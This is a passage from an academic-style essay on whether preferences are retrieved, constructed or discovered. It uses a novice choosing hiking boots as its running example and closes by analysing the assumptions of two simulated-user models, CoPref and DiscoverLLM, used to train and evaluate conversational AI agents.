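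Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, call this account query theory. They used it to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Their participants listed their thoughts while setting a price, and the researchers scored the order of those thoughts as

score = 2(M₋ − M₊) / n,

where M₊ is the median position in the list of thoughts that raise the object's value, M₋ is the median position of thoughts that lower it, and n is the number of thoughts. The score is 1 if every favourable thought comes first and −1 if every unfavourable thought does. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. The difference is in the predicted direction, though buyers also tended to start with the good points, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. When the researchers told people to begin with the thoughts that they would normally have left until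 later, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared.

Stephen Hoch had already tested the effect of order in experiments from the 1980s, which Weber and Johnson describe. Participants listed reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they wouldn't, some starting with the reasons for and others with the reasons against. People gave more reasons in whichever list came first, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. The order shouldn't have mattered if they were only reporting a preference they already held.

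In a further study, Hoch added a delay between the lists and the prediction, and the second list then had more influence than the first. Weber and Johnson take this as evidence for memory interference, which is known to be brief. The brevity of interference explains why the first list lost its advantage, but not why the second list became more influential.

Query theory suggests how an agent could change the novice's ranking just by changing the order of its questions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she could think of six reasons to choose the light pair, such as how tired her legs get on stairs, and four to choose the grippy pair, such as a friend's broken wrist. She gives them all equal weight, but recalling one set first halves the number she can recall from the other.

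- If the agent asks about weight first, she thinks of all six considerations for the light pair. When it then asks about grip, she can recall only two of the four. The light pair wins, 6 to 2.
- If the agent asks about grip first, she thinks of all four considerations for the grippy pair, and then only three of the six about weight. The grippy pair wins, 4 to 3.

In general, let L be the number of considerations for lightness, G the number for grip and r the fraction of the second set that she can still recall. The light pair wins when weight comes first if L > rG, and the grippy pair wins when grip comes first if G > rL. The order of the questions therefore decides the outcome whenever

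r < L/G < 1/r.

With r = ½, the order matters unless one side has at least twice as many considerations as the other. A hiker who has fallen badly and can think of 13 reasons to want grip would choose the grippy pair in either order. The novice's choice would depend on which feature she was asked about first, and an agent might start with weight merely because the shop's website lists it first.

Considerations can come to mind without a question to prompt them. Naomi Mandel and Eric Johnson put a background of blue sky and clouds on the first page of an online furniture shop, after finding that it made people think of comfort. Visitors who saw the clouds were more likely than others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Research on this effect, called priming, has a mixed record. Weber and Johnson also cite an experiment in which people walked more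 slowly after reading words associated with old age, a result that other psychologists later failed to reproduce.

### How a leaning changes the weights

In the mechanisms described so far, a person's considerations mostly determine her choice, but in constraint satisfaction models, her emerging choice also changes how much the considerations count. These models represent the options and the reasons for and against them as a network. Compatible elements strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until the network is consistent. A slight leaning towards the grippy boot makes grip seem more important, which strengthens the leaning.

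A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the novice's weights are 1.05 for grip and 1 for lightness, so under the logistic choice rule she would pick the grippy boot 51% of the time. Each time she reconsiders, half the difference between the weights moves from lightness to grip. This doubles the difference, so after five rounds it has grown from 0.05 to 1.6. Her weights are now about 1.83 and 0.23, and she would pick the grippy boot 83% of the time, even though she has learned nothing new about boots.

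Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, looked for such shifts in 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students first rated how desirable various job features were and how important commute, office, salary and vacation were. After a short unrelated task, they imagined receiving two job offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and offered minimal vacation. The other paid $800 more than the average and had a better vacation package, but came with a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students chose an offer and then rated everything again.

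Their ratings had moved to support the offers they chose. Students who took the better-paid job now liked its salary more and disliked its cubicle less, and those who took the other job shifted the opposite way. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance they gave to the dimensions on which the chosen offer was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57. The average for the dimensions on which it was better rose only from 5.7 to 5.9, which could easily have been chance. The students seem to have made the choice easier mainly by caring less about what they were giving up, though most of these shifts faded within a week.

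Because these students gave their second ratings after choosing, they might have been justifying their decisions. Simon and colleagues reply that several earlier experiments also measured people's views before the decision and found that most of the shift had already happened by then. If so, the timing of an agent's questions matters too. The novice could give weight a lower rating if the agent asks how much it matters once she is leaning towards the heavy pair than if it asks before showing her any boots.

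### Whether the view predicts anything

An obvious objection is that a theory that allows the novice to give any answer can't be wrong. If she chooses grip, the theorist can credit the order of the questions, and if she chooses lightness, something else about the conversation. The mechanisms meet this objection to the extent that they fix in advance which way her answer will move:

- Asking first whether she would pay more or less than $220 should lead her to name a higher price than asking about $90. Merely showing her a $220 price tag shouldn't have this effect, because Weber and Johnson report that people have to use an anchor in a judgment for it to work.
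- If novices generally think safety matters more than weight, more of them should favour the grippy pair when they choose between the two than when they state how many extra grams they would accept for the grip.
- Shoppers who restructure the problem should mention fewer drawbacks of the pair they eventually take just before choosing than they did at the start.
- Novices who think about grip first should choose the grippy pair more often than novices who think about weight first, as long as they choose immediately. After a delay, the advantage should disappear or even pass to whichever feature came second.
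- While a novice is coming to favour one pair, she should give less importance to the advantages of the other. Someone who rates the same features without having to choose should show no such change.

If people simply retrieved their preferences, none of these changes should affect their answers. Careless answering would make the answers vary, but in no particular direction.

The objection still has some force, because several of these predictions require knowledge that researchers often lack. To predict which boot a novice will choose, they need to know which feature she considers most important or which question she will search her memory to answer first. Weber and Johnson admit that researchers can't yet tell in advance which point of comparison people will use in a given task. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the order of the questions, but an agent talking to a stranger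 can't be sure what she thought about before the conversation began. The mechanisms can also lead to conflicting predictions. If an agent asks about weight first and then offers a choice between two pairs, query theory predicts that she will choose the light pair, while prominence predicts the grippy one, and neither account specifies how large its effect is.

A defender of the retrieval view could accept all these effects and call them measurement error. Weber and Johnson themselves hold that people neither build their preferences from nothing each time nor keep them entirely fixed, and in query theory people do retrieve reasons. The novice in the illustration had six considerations for lightness and four for grip. Perhaps she preferred the light pair all along, and being asked about grip first led her to give the wrong answer.

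This reply works in the illustration only because every consideration counted equally, so they could simply be added up. Slovic quotes David Krantz's suggestion that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals that can't be measured against one another. Walasek and Brown (2023) similarly argue that people have no general psychological scale on which they can value all options or their features. If they are right, the novice could recall every relevant consideration and still have to decide how much tired legs count against a broken wrist.

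## The discovery view, in which people recognise what they could not state

A novice choosing boots who can't decide how much tired legs matter compared with a broken wrist could walk up a wet hill in each pair. On the discovery view, she would learn from the walks which pair she had preferred all along. Like the construction view, this view accepts that she could not have named the pair in advance and that her early answers might have varied with the agent's questions. But it holds that those answers could be mistaken, because there was already a fact about which pair would suit her.

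Economists who hold this view mostly argue that people discover their preferences through practice. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson puts more weight on contact with the product itself.

### Practice, feedback and incentives

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He holds that everyone has coherent preferences, though their decisions may not reveal them. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott treats rationality as a "process of discovery". Biases can influence people who face an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and strong enough incentives they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. The novice talking to an agent has had no practice or feedback, and a careless answer has no consequences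 for her until she buys. On Plott's view, her answers could therefore change with the order of the questions, and what she buys after wearing out a few pairs of shoes would be better evidence of her preferences.

Ten years earlier, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour. He wrote that economists kept it because no alternative accomplished as much. The 1996 hypothesis gives economists another reason to keep the theory, since many of its failures in tests could reflect beginners' mistakes.

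This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that inconsistent people needed more practice. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, tried to address this problem by working out which distortions experimenters should expect if the hypothesis were true. They argued for a design in which each person faces only one distinct choice for real. In tests of this kind, people still violated the independence axiom of the standard theory of choice between gambles, which requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Sugden adds that violations often persisted after repeated practice with money at stake, though Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence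 for the hypothesis as mixed.

Sugden recounts a different objection from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that Plott uses economics to explain consistent choices and psychology only to explain deviations from them. Kahneman compared this to studying visual illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance in clear air too. Similarly, a novice might pick the wrong boots by attending to whichever feature seems most important, and a year later pick the right ones by the same method. If so, she may still be constructing her choices after they have settled.

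### Choices that settle too early

Even if people have fixed preferences, they may never discover them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, ran an online experiment in which 646 people spent a small budget on bread and imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points, which the researchers converted to money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess at it until they bought that fruit.

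Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points and a participant guesses 60. Buying one instead of bread looks like a loss of 5 points, so she may never try it. With a budget of three units, she gives up 30 points in every round where that fruit is the best on offer. If she had guessed too high, she would have bought the fruit and corrected her mistake. People therefore become too pessimistic, on average, about things they haven't tried.

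Participants did reverse their choices, mostly in the early rounds. By the time their choices settled, they had learned the values of most fruits but not all, and their losses from the untried ones levelled off above zero. People with smaller budgets or fewer rounds left more fruits untried. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, shows mathematically that choices eventually stabilise but need not stabilise at a person's true preferences. For example, a hiker who has bought light boots for ten years may never have worn a heavy pair.

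Delaney and colleagues assigned the values themselves, so their experiment shows how discovery would work if people had fixed preferences, not that people have them. They also study only what earlier economists called value learning, or finding out one's own tastes. On this account, the novice can do that only by wearing the boots. If the agent shows her only boots like those she has already said she likes, she won't find out whether she underrated other kinds.

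### A "medium" pillow

In his 2008 paper, published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* with commentaries from other researchers, Simonson argued that his field had drawn sweeping conclusions from a narrow set of experiments. He had helped produce some of the best-known evidence for preference construction, and he did not dispute that it often matters.

Simonson argues in part that people struggle to judge absolute values. Someone who reads that a pillow is "medium" can't tell whether she will like it. She can more easily judge that one pillow is firmer than another, so she relies on whatever comparison is available. The novice has the same trouble with a 5 mm lug, which looks deep next to a 3 mm one and shallow next to a 7 mm one. If her choice changes when an experimenter changes the other boots on display, Simonson would say that she didn't know how much grip 5 mm provides. She could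 still have a stable preference for a certain amount of grip.

He also objects to the tasks, arguing that some of the key demonstrations were rather unusual and may have "benefited" from the effects they were meant to demonstrate. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) add in *The Synthesis of Preference* that experimenters who know how context sways people can choose options and settings that produce the effect, and that an effect produced this way is weak evidence of how often it happens in shops. Most studies also measure preferences at the moment of decision, and few check whether the effect lasts or whether people feel differently once they use what they chose.

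A well-known effect shows how much such experiments can depend on stable preferences. Suppose the novice is torn between a grippy boot and a light one, and the shop adds a third, as heavy as the grippy boot but with less grip. Few people want the third boot, but it makes the grippy one more attractive, because the grippy one is clearly better than it. Kivetz and colleagues point out that this works only on someone who already prefers more grip to less. The experiment shows that her trade-off between grip and weight can change, but only if she already knows that more grip and less weight are better.

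Simonson proposes that people have inherent preferences rather than a list of ready answers. He defines these as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has over a long period, even before anyone tests them. People may be receptive to combinations of features that nobody has made yet. His own example is a pillow. According to Kivetz and colleagues, he was satisfied with how he slept until he came across a pillow that attracted him at once. On his view, he had been disposed to like it for years, much as sugar is soluble before anyone drops it into water. He thinks experience brings out such dormant dispositions because people then have fewer reference points to distract them.

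### Whether trying a product reveals a taste or shapes it

In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), Bettman, Luce and Payne object that stable preferences are compatible with construction, that construction affects how much people enjoy things as well as what they expect to enjoy, and that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. They would rather study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

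Simonson's argument loses little if constructed preferences can be stable. Hoeffler and Ariely found that facing trade-offs and choosing repeatedly make them more stable, which could explain why an experienced hiker always buys the same kind of boot. It doesn't explain as easily a strong reaction on first contact, before the person has had a chance to repeat a choice. If novices with similar feet all liked the same boot the first time they tried it on, in different shops and from different displays, repetition couldn't be the reason. Simonson's single pillow is much weaker evidence. Kivetz and colleagues ask whether something in the shop might have made it appealing without even an expert on such influences noticing.

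The point about enjoyment is more damaging, because Simonson relies on experience to reveal what people were disposed to like. Keys and Schwartz (2007) argue that the way people decide often "leaks" into their experience of what they chose. A diner who struggled to choose between two dishes may enjoy a good meal less because the conflict lingers. They also say researchers have paid too little attention to the evidence on this leakage. If leakage is common, the novice who agonised over the heavy boots could find them less comfortable than someone who picked them quickly.

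In three studies, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2006) found that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even when they have already sampled it. Their title, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat, and they pay him for a turn. The same three had reported in *Coherent arbitrariness* (2003) that experience with a good did not make people's valuations of it any less arbitrary.

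Simonson's best answer is to narrow his claim to experiences that are hard to misread. Stephen Hoch's *Product experience is seductive* argues that people can learn quickly from clear feedback, but that most experience is ambiguous to some degree. A boot that crushes the novice's toes gives her clear feedback, and the agent is unlikely to make her enjoy it by describing it cleverly beforehand. Whether a stiff boot feels "supportive" or "clumsy" on a short walk is much more open to suggestion. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) also gives Simonson's view some support. It reports five experiments in which people who relied more on their emotional reactions made more consistent choices between products. However, the situation could still have produced those reactions, even if they were consistent.

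The number of tries a person needs also matters. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, a paper on acquired tastes, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) treat discovering a hidden preference as the simplest case of lasting change, since people only have to try a new behaviour once. If the novice dislikes heavy boots on her first hike and loves them by her tenth, she may have acquired a taste for them, and her initial dislike would have accurately reflected her preference at the time.

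### Dispositions towards speed, comfort and sweetness

Bettman, Luce and Payne's complaint that "inherent" is unclear seems partly justified in the case of the pillow, since it seems odd to say that a person has always preferred a product he had never heard of. Kivetz and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to Simonson, try to avoid this problem by describing the disposition more generally. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time she tastes both. A computer buyer may have a lasting wish for speed but work out only in the shop whether that means a faster processor or more cores. They call qualities such as sweetness, speed and comfort meta-attributes. The novice's wish to feel steady on her feet would be a disposition of this kind, and her preference for a 5 mm lug would be a specific form of it.

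To show how the stable and the local parts might combine, they use a formula that Amos Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here v(x) is the value of option x to the person in any context, g(x, S) is the value x gains or loses from the set of options S around it, and θ is the weight of the context. If θ is zero, the context makes no difference. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that θ could vary with the person, the product and the setting, so the novice might have a low θ for ankle support and a high one for lug depth. They also expect v to change slowly as people learn and age, while g changes with each new display.

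The synthesis narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Kivetz and colleagues allow that a local influence can have lasting effects on the stable part of a preference. They also warn that a preference may look stable only because a person keeps constructing it in the same context. They admit that it is currently hard to test or disprove the claim that a particular choice came from an inherent preference. Any surprising choice could reflect an unmeasured disposition or an unnoticed cue.

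### Two conversations with the same information

A fairer test would take many similar people and vary how they reach their choice. Suppose a researcher recruits people who have never hiked and randomly assigns each to one of two conversations. In the weight-first conversation, the agent first discusses tired legs and has the person try the light boots. In the grip-first conversation, it first discusses slipping on wet rock and has the person try the grippy boots. By the end, everyone has heard the same facts and walked the same route in both pairs, and each person picks a pair to keep.

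If novices discover a preference they already had, the two groups should make the same choices. If they construct one along the way, more people in the grip-first group should keep the grippy pair.

The 1993 formula shows what the difference might look like, with the conversation taking the place of the surrounding options. Let d be how much more the grippy boot is worth to a typical novice in any context, and let c be what the conversation adds to that lead. Under the same logistic choice rule as before,

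P(she keeps the grippy boot) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + θc)).

Suppose d is 0.4, and c is 0.8 after the grip-first conversation and −0.8 after the weight-first one. If θ is 0, 60% of each group keeps the grippy boot. If θ is 1, 77% of the grip-first group keeps it, compared with 40% of the weight-first group.

Suppose the researcher had run only the grip-first conversation and 77% had kept the grippy boot. The total d + θc must be about 1.2. The novices could have had a strong prior preference for grip (d = 1.2, θ = 0), or a mild one that the conversation strengthened (d = 0.4, θc = 0.8), and the data fit both equally well. Running the same conversation with thousands more people would only measure the total more precisely.

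For the same reason, one customer's satisfaction can't show whether she discovered her preference or formed it during the conversation. If the novice tries on the heavy pair and says it is exactly what she wanted, she may have recognised an old disposition, or the conversation may have led her to a preference that now feels old. Having her then go through the weight-first conversation wouldn't help much, because she would remember what she chose. The researcher needs a comparable person who had the other conversation.

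The conversations must also be equally informative. If only one agent explains what lugs do, the groups will probably choose differently whichever view is right, because one group lacks a fact. Delaney and colleagues' fruits show that what people try matters as much as what they are told, since people with fixed tastes can make different choices if they sample different things. The order of the facts shouldn't add information either. Someone updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whichever fact she hears first, but she might reasonably guess that the agent starts with whatever matters most. Telling everyone that a coin toss decided the order would remove that clue.

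Hoeffler, Ariely and West (2006) come close to this test in *Path dependent preferences*, and their work shows why the condition is important. They predicted that people's starting point would influence which region of the options they sampled first, and that good early experiences would keep them there. Across four studies, people whose first experiences were favourable searched less, tried a narrower range and developed their preferences less. This path dependence is what the construction view predicts, but people with fixed tastes who stopped looking too early would behave the same way, because people who search less also learn less.

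Neither result of the two-conversation test would be conclusive on its own. If 60% of each group choose the grippy pair, every novice may have had a definite preference, or each may have picked at random with a 60% chance of choosing grip. To tell these apart, the researcher could bring people back much later for the other conversation and see whether the same individuals chose grip again. The two conversations can also share an influence, such as a worried tone about safety that leads both groups to lean towards grip. The retrieval view predicts convergence as well, so a third group should hear the facts and name a pair without trying any boots. If trying the boots makes no difference to what people choose, they had little left to discover by trying them.

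Sample size matters more when testing the discovery view, which predicts no difference between the groups, because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. A study with 25 or so people per group would detect a gap as large as 77% to 40% four times out of five. Detecting a gap of 65% to 55% as reliably would take about 370 per group. Simulated users with fixed targets could not replace people in this test, because their choices would converge by design.

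If the groups do differ, a defender of discovery can argue that Plott never claimed people find their preferences in one afternoon, and that the researcher should let the novices hike in both pairs for a season and ask again. A gap that closed as they gained experience would favour discovery, as long as both groups had settled on a choice and weren't simply forgetting the conversation. It would count against Plott's hypothesis if each group grew more attached to the boots its conversation had favoured.

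In a 2015 email to Sugden, Kahneman described two informal observations that resemble this test. In one, people imagined going to a play and finding that they had lost either their ticket or its price in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then switched to buying when they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket, and didn't change their answer when asked about the lost ticket. Both groups ended up choosing to buy, which Kahneman took as a sign that people see buying as closer to what they really want.

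The other observation concerned a choice between public health programmes, which people judge differently depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost. When Kahneman confronted people with their conflicting answers, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer to them. He concluded that for some choices the "true self" has no answer, so completeness fails. Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult, and suspects that their judgments about which answer is truer also depend on the context. If the novice were shown that she chose grip after one conversation and lightness after another, she might say at once which answer was the mistake, or she might have no idea.

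## Formal models of a user whose preferences grow during a conversation

An agent can't help a simulated novice work out which boots she wants if she already knows. Most of the user simulators described earlier have this limitation, and two models from 2026 try to remove it. In CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences" (Saracay and colleagues, June 2026), a shopper starts with views on a few features and gains others when the agent helps her in the right way. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) had proposed a similar model for people who ask an AI assistant to write or draw something.

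Both models specify when the user gains a preference and what that preference will be, so readers can check which of the three views each model represents.

### What the user wants and what she can report

CoPref describes the items in a catalogue by a set of features F, such as price and lug depth. The value of item x on feature f is φ(x, f). The user has a latent target item, x*, and her preferred value on each feature is the target's value, φ(x*, f). If the target is a boot with 5 mm lugs, her preferred lug depth is 5 mm, even if she has never heard of lugs.

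The user's preference state Sₜ is the set of features on which she has formed a preference by turn t. A turn is one message from her and one reply from the agent. If a feature is in Sₜ, she can tell the agent which value she prefers. If it isn't, the simulator has her say something like "I don't know yet". At the end of the conversation, the agent recommends some items, and she judges them only by the features in her final state.

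The retrieval view assumes the special case in which Sₜ = F at every turn. The user can answer any question from the start, so the agent only has to ask. Every other user in the model starts with a smaller state, which the agent has to enlarge.

### Search, experience and credence features

How the agent can enlarge the state depends on the type of feature. Saracay and colleagues take their three types from information economics. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* distinguishes search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before buying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which she can't (the taste of a brand of canned tuna).

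Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category of credence goods in 1973. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a buyer of such a good can observe how much she benefits from it but can't judge whether she got the type she needed. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) gives car repairs and medical treatment as examples. A driver can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

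A single product can belong to both types, since a shopper can check the price of a boot on a website but not its comfort. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) therefore applies the terms search and experience to attributes instead of goods. CoPref does the same, and also lets the type of a feature vary between users, because an experienced hiker can answer questions that a novice can't.

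CoPref also changes what "search", "experience" and "credence" mean. The economists used these terms for what a buyer can find out about a product, whereas Saracay and colleagues use them for what she can find out about her own wants. Someone buying tuna may know what taste she likes but not whether this tin has it. The novice can read on a website that a boot is wide but not know whether she wants a wide boot. As a result, some features change type. The style of a dress is a search quality for Nelson, but in CoPref it is an experience feature for anyone who has to look at some dresses before she knows which style she likes. Credence features also become easier to deal with. A driver may doubt a mechanic's explanation because he is selling the repair, but in CoPref one explanation is enough.

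The agent has three kinds of dialogue action:

- A clarifying question adds search features to the user's state.
- An example adds experience features, and search features too.
- A technical explanation adds credence features, and search features too.

The state then changes by the rule

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features that the agent's message at turn t refers to through a suitable action}.

In the simulator, a language model identifies which features the agent's message refers to. A passage counts as an explanation only if it devotes at least a paragraph to one feature, and the user can reveal at most five features per turn. On a sample of 50 questions, the language model agreed with human readers 74% of the time. It too often found no relevant feature, so the simulated user sometimes says she doesn't know when the agent has asked a good question.

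Saracay and colleagues also have to decide which features belong to which type for each simulated user. They base each user on a real customer, take one of that customer's latest purchases or favourites as the target, and compare how common the target's value is in the catalogue with how common it is among the customer's other purchases:

s = log₂(share of the catalogue / share of her purchases).

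If s is below −1, the value's share of a customer's past purchases is more than twice its share of the catalogue, and the feature is a search feature. If s is 1 or more, or she has never bought an item with this value, it is a credence feature. Otherwise it is an experience feature. Suppose 20% of the shoes in a catalogue are wide. Fit is a search feature for a customer if 50% of her past purchases were wide (s = −1.3), an experience feature if 25% were (s = −0.3), and a credence feature if 5% were (s = 2).

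Purchases seem a poor guide to which preferences a person can state. This method classifies waterproofing as an experience feature for all 100 simulated clothes shoppers, though most people could presumably say whether they want a waterproof jacket. It classifies the author's name as a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, so none of them can say which authors they want to read until the agent has explained authors to them.

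The method also limits how much questions can help. The average clothes shopper's target has about 37 relevant features, and she knows four of them at the start. Only six are search features, so an agent that just asks questions can raise her total from four to six, however well it asks. If such an agent failed, the failure would result from how the designers sorted the features and wouldn't be evidence about people.

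### Three turns about boots

Suppose the features are F = {price, size, fit, lug depth}. The target is a wide size 39 boot with 5 mm lugs, priced at $150 or less. This time, the novice mentions only her budget, so S₁ = {price}. For her, size is a search feature, fit is an experience feature and lug depth is a credence feature.

| Turn | Agent's message | Feature added | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
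| 1 | Asks about size, fit and lug depth | Size | S₂ = {price, size} |
| 2 | Shows a narrow boot and a wide boot | Fit | S₃ = {price, size, fit} |
| 3 | Explains what lugs do, and compares depths from 3 to 7 mm | Lug depth | S₄ = {price, size, fit, lug depth} |

After the first turn, she gives her size and says she doesn't know about the rest. After the second, she asks for a wide boot. The narrow boot alone would have been enough, because in CoPref an example with the wrong value still makes her notice the feature, and she then asks for the right one. Mentioning the lug depth of both boots wouldn't have helped, since examples don't add credence features. After the third turn, S₄ = F, and she can answer as well as the user of the retrieval view.

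Now suppose that in the third turn the agent asks about lug depth again instead of explaining it. She still doesn't know, and her state stays at {price, size, fit}. The agent recommends two wide boots in her size at $140. Boot A has 5 mm lugs and boot B has 3 mm lugs. A simple way to represent her choice is to count the features in her state on which each boot has her preferred value:

| | Matches without the explanation | Matches with the explanation |
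|---|---|---|
| Boot A (5 mm) | 3 | 4 |
| Boot B (3 mm) | 3 | 3 |

Without the explanation, the boots tie, so she guesses and picks the target half the time; with it, she picks boot A. In CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on CoPref, the agent recommends five items. If all five differed only in lug depth, she would pick the target 20% of the time, even though the agent had recommended it. A real novice might go by how chunky the soles look instead of guessing at random.

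### A tree of intents

Kim and colleagues model a different difficulty, that people often have a vague wish before a specific one. They call the user's requirements intents and arrange them in trees, from general to specific. In their example, someone asks for a poem that includes an animal. Below "animal" in the tree is "pet", and below "pet" are the intents that the pet is a cat and that it is indoors. A user can have several trees, such as one for the subject and another for the tone. Kivetz and colleagues similarly suggest that a lasting wish for something general, such as speed in a computer, becomes specific only in the shop.

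Let Iₜ be the set of intents that the user has discovered by turn t. The intents she could discover next are

R(Iₜ) = {intents not in Iₜ whose parent is in Iₜ}.

The simulated user can't discover that she wants a cat before discovering that she wants a pet. But one reply can reveal intents at several levels, because when a draft satisfies an intent, the simulator then checks the intents below it. A draft about a cat asleep on a sofa would reveal "pet", "cat" and "indoors" together.

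Each intent is in one of three states. If it is undiscovered, the user can say that something is wrong but not what would be better. If it is emerging, she can hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal. If it is discovered, she can state it outright.

The user discovers an intent immediately if the agent asks about that particular possibility or produces something that satisfies it. Asking "Would you like a cat?" has this effect, but "What type of pet?" is too general. CoPref is stricter: no question can add a credence feature, so asking the novice whether she wanted 5 mm lugs would not add that feature.

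The agent can also help by offering a related but wrong option, such as a dog when the user's hidden intent is a cat. In the simulator, this is tangential engagement. Each intent has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option counts for 0.25. If the options in one reply add up to more than the threshold, the intent moves up one state and the threshold returns to its original value. Otherwise, the simulator subtracts their total from the threshold, so later options need a smaller total to move the intent up.

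Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the agent offers one wrong pet per turn. A dog lowers the threshold to 0.35 and a rabbit to 0.10. A hamster then exceeds it, and "cat" becomes emerging. Three more wrong pets would make it discovered. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the user needs to see five wrong options, one at a time, to learn what one right option would have shown her at once. Kim and colleagues' simulated conversations last only five turns, so an agent can't rely on wrong options to help the user discover her preferences.

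### The reward for one reply

Kim and colleagues use this simulated user to train language models. After each reply, the model receives a reward

R = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1).

The first part is the number of intents that the reply revealed. The second is a penalty for length. Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply, τ is the number allowed without penalty, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. In most of the training, τ is 250 and λ is 0.001.

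Say the user has discovered only that she wants an animal in her poem. The agent replies with three possible openings, 650 tokens in all, and one of them describes the cat on the sofa. The reply reveals three intents, and the penalty is 0.001 × (650 − 250) = 0.4, so

R = 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

Asking "What kind of animal?" would have revealed nothing and earned the agent 0, while asking "Would you like it to be a pet?" would have earned it 1.

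The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 1,250 tokens. A very long reply that reveals one intent therefore earns 0, the same as a short question that reveals none, and a very long reply that reveals three still earns 2. Kim and colleagues capped the penalty to put discovery ahead of brevity. An emerging intent earns nothing, so the agent gets no immediate credit for a reply that brings the user only partway to an intent. The reward also counts every intent equally, whether it concerns the subject of a poem or a minor detail.

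### What the two models assume

Both models assume that preferences only accumulate (Sₜ ⊆ Sₜ₊₁ and Iₜ ⊆ Iₜ₊₁), so users never forget a preference or change their minds. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people do both, and argue that leaving this out makes their simulated users easier to help.

Kim and colleagues checked the assumption against conversations between 75 people and AI writing assistants. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers read the flagged conversations to confirm them. They confirmed reversals in only four of the 75, such as a person who asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. This supports the assumption for a single short writing session, although the method would miss any reversal the language model failed to flag. It is weaker evidence that people had their preferences beforehand, since someone can also stick to a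 preference they have just formed.

In both models, a single action can also be enough to produce a preference. In CoPref, one suitable example or explanation always is, though Saracay and colleagues note that a person might realise they need an explanation only after looking at examples. In their own small study, one explanation didn't always produce a preference. In DiscoverLLM, suggestions that nearly match can add up over several turns, but one that matches is still enough. The simulator also deals with one tree at a time, so a good suggestion about tone has no effect while the user still has something to discover about the subject. Kim and colleagues found that people moved back and forth between aspects like these in 11 of the 75 conversations.

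The most important shared assumption is that the designers fix the user's final preferences in advance. CoPref's target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. DiscoverLLM starts from finished works, including stories posted on Reddit, news articles and drawings. A language model lists the specific requirements that each work meets, makes them gradually more general and arranges the resulting intents in trees, with an average of 27 intents per work. The simulated user starts near the top of these trees and moves down to the specific requirements that the finished work meets.

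The trees are reasonable but imperfect. Crowdworkers who rated 314 pairs of neighbouring intents judged that about 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the lower intent was meaningfully more specific. Even a perfect tree would only describe the finished work, so it wouldn't show that the writer began with the general intents and then arrived at the specific ones.

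### Why both are models of discovery

Slovic's construction view requires that the way an agent fills a user's gaps can affect what she ends up wanting. In these models, the user starts out with gaps, but how the agent fills them cannot change her final preferences.

In CoPref, the novice's preferred value is φ(x*, f) however she comes to know it. Two conversations can leave her with views on different features, but if both add lug depth to her state, she wants 5 mm after each. The order of the agent's messages doesn't matter either, apart from the limit of five features per turn, because the rule only adds features to a set. In DiscoverLLM, the order can affect how much the user discovers in five turns, but it can't change the underlying preference, for example from a cat to a dog.

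In the CoPref simulator, an explanation adds a credence feature to the user's state only if it covers the target's value for that feature. In one of the examples that Saracay and colleagues give the simulator, the agent discusses how materials affect the look of a dress and recommends cotton and polyester, but the user's target is viscose, so the simulator adds nothing to her state. A real shopper who had never thought about fabric might well decide on cotton, and on the construction view she would then have a preference for cotton. CoPref can't represent this, because it checks the target before adding a preference.

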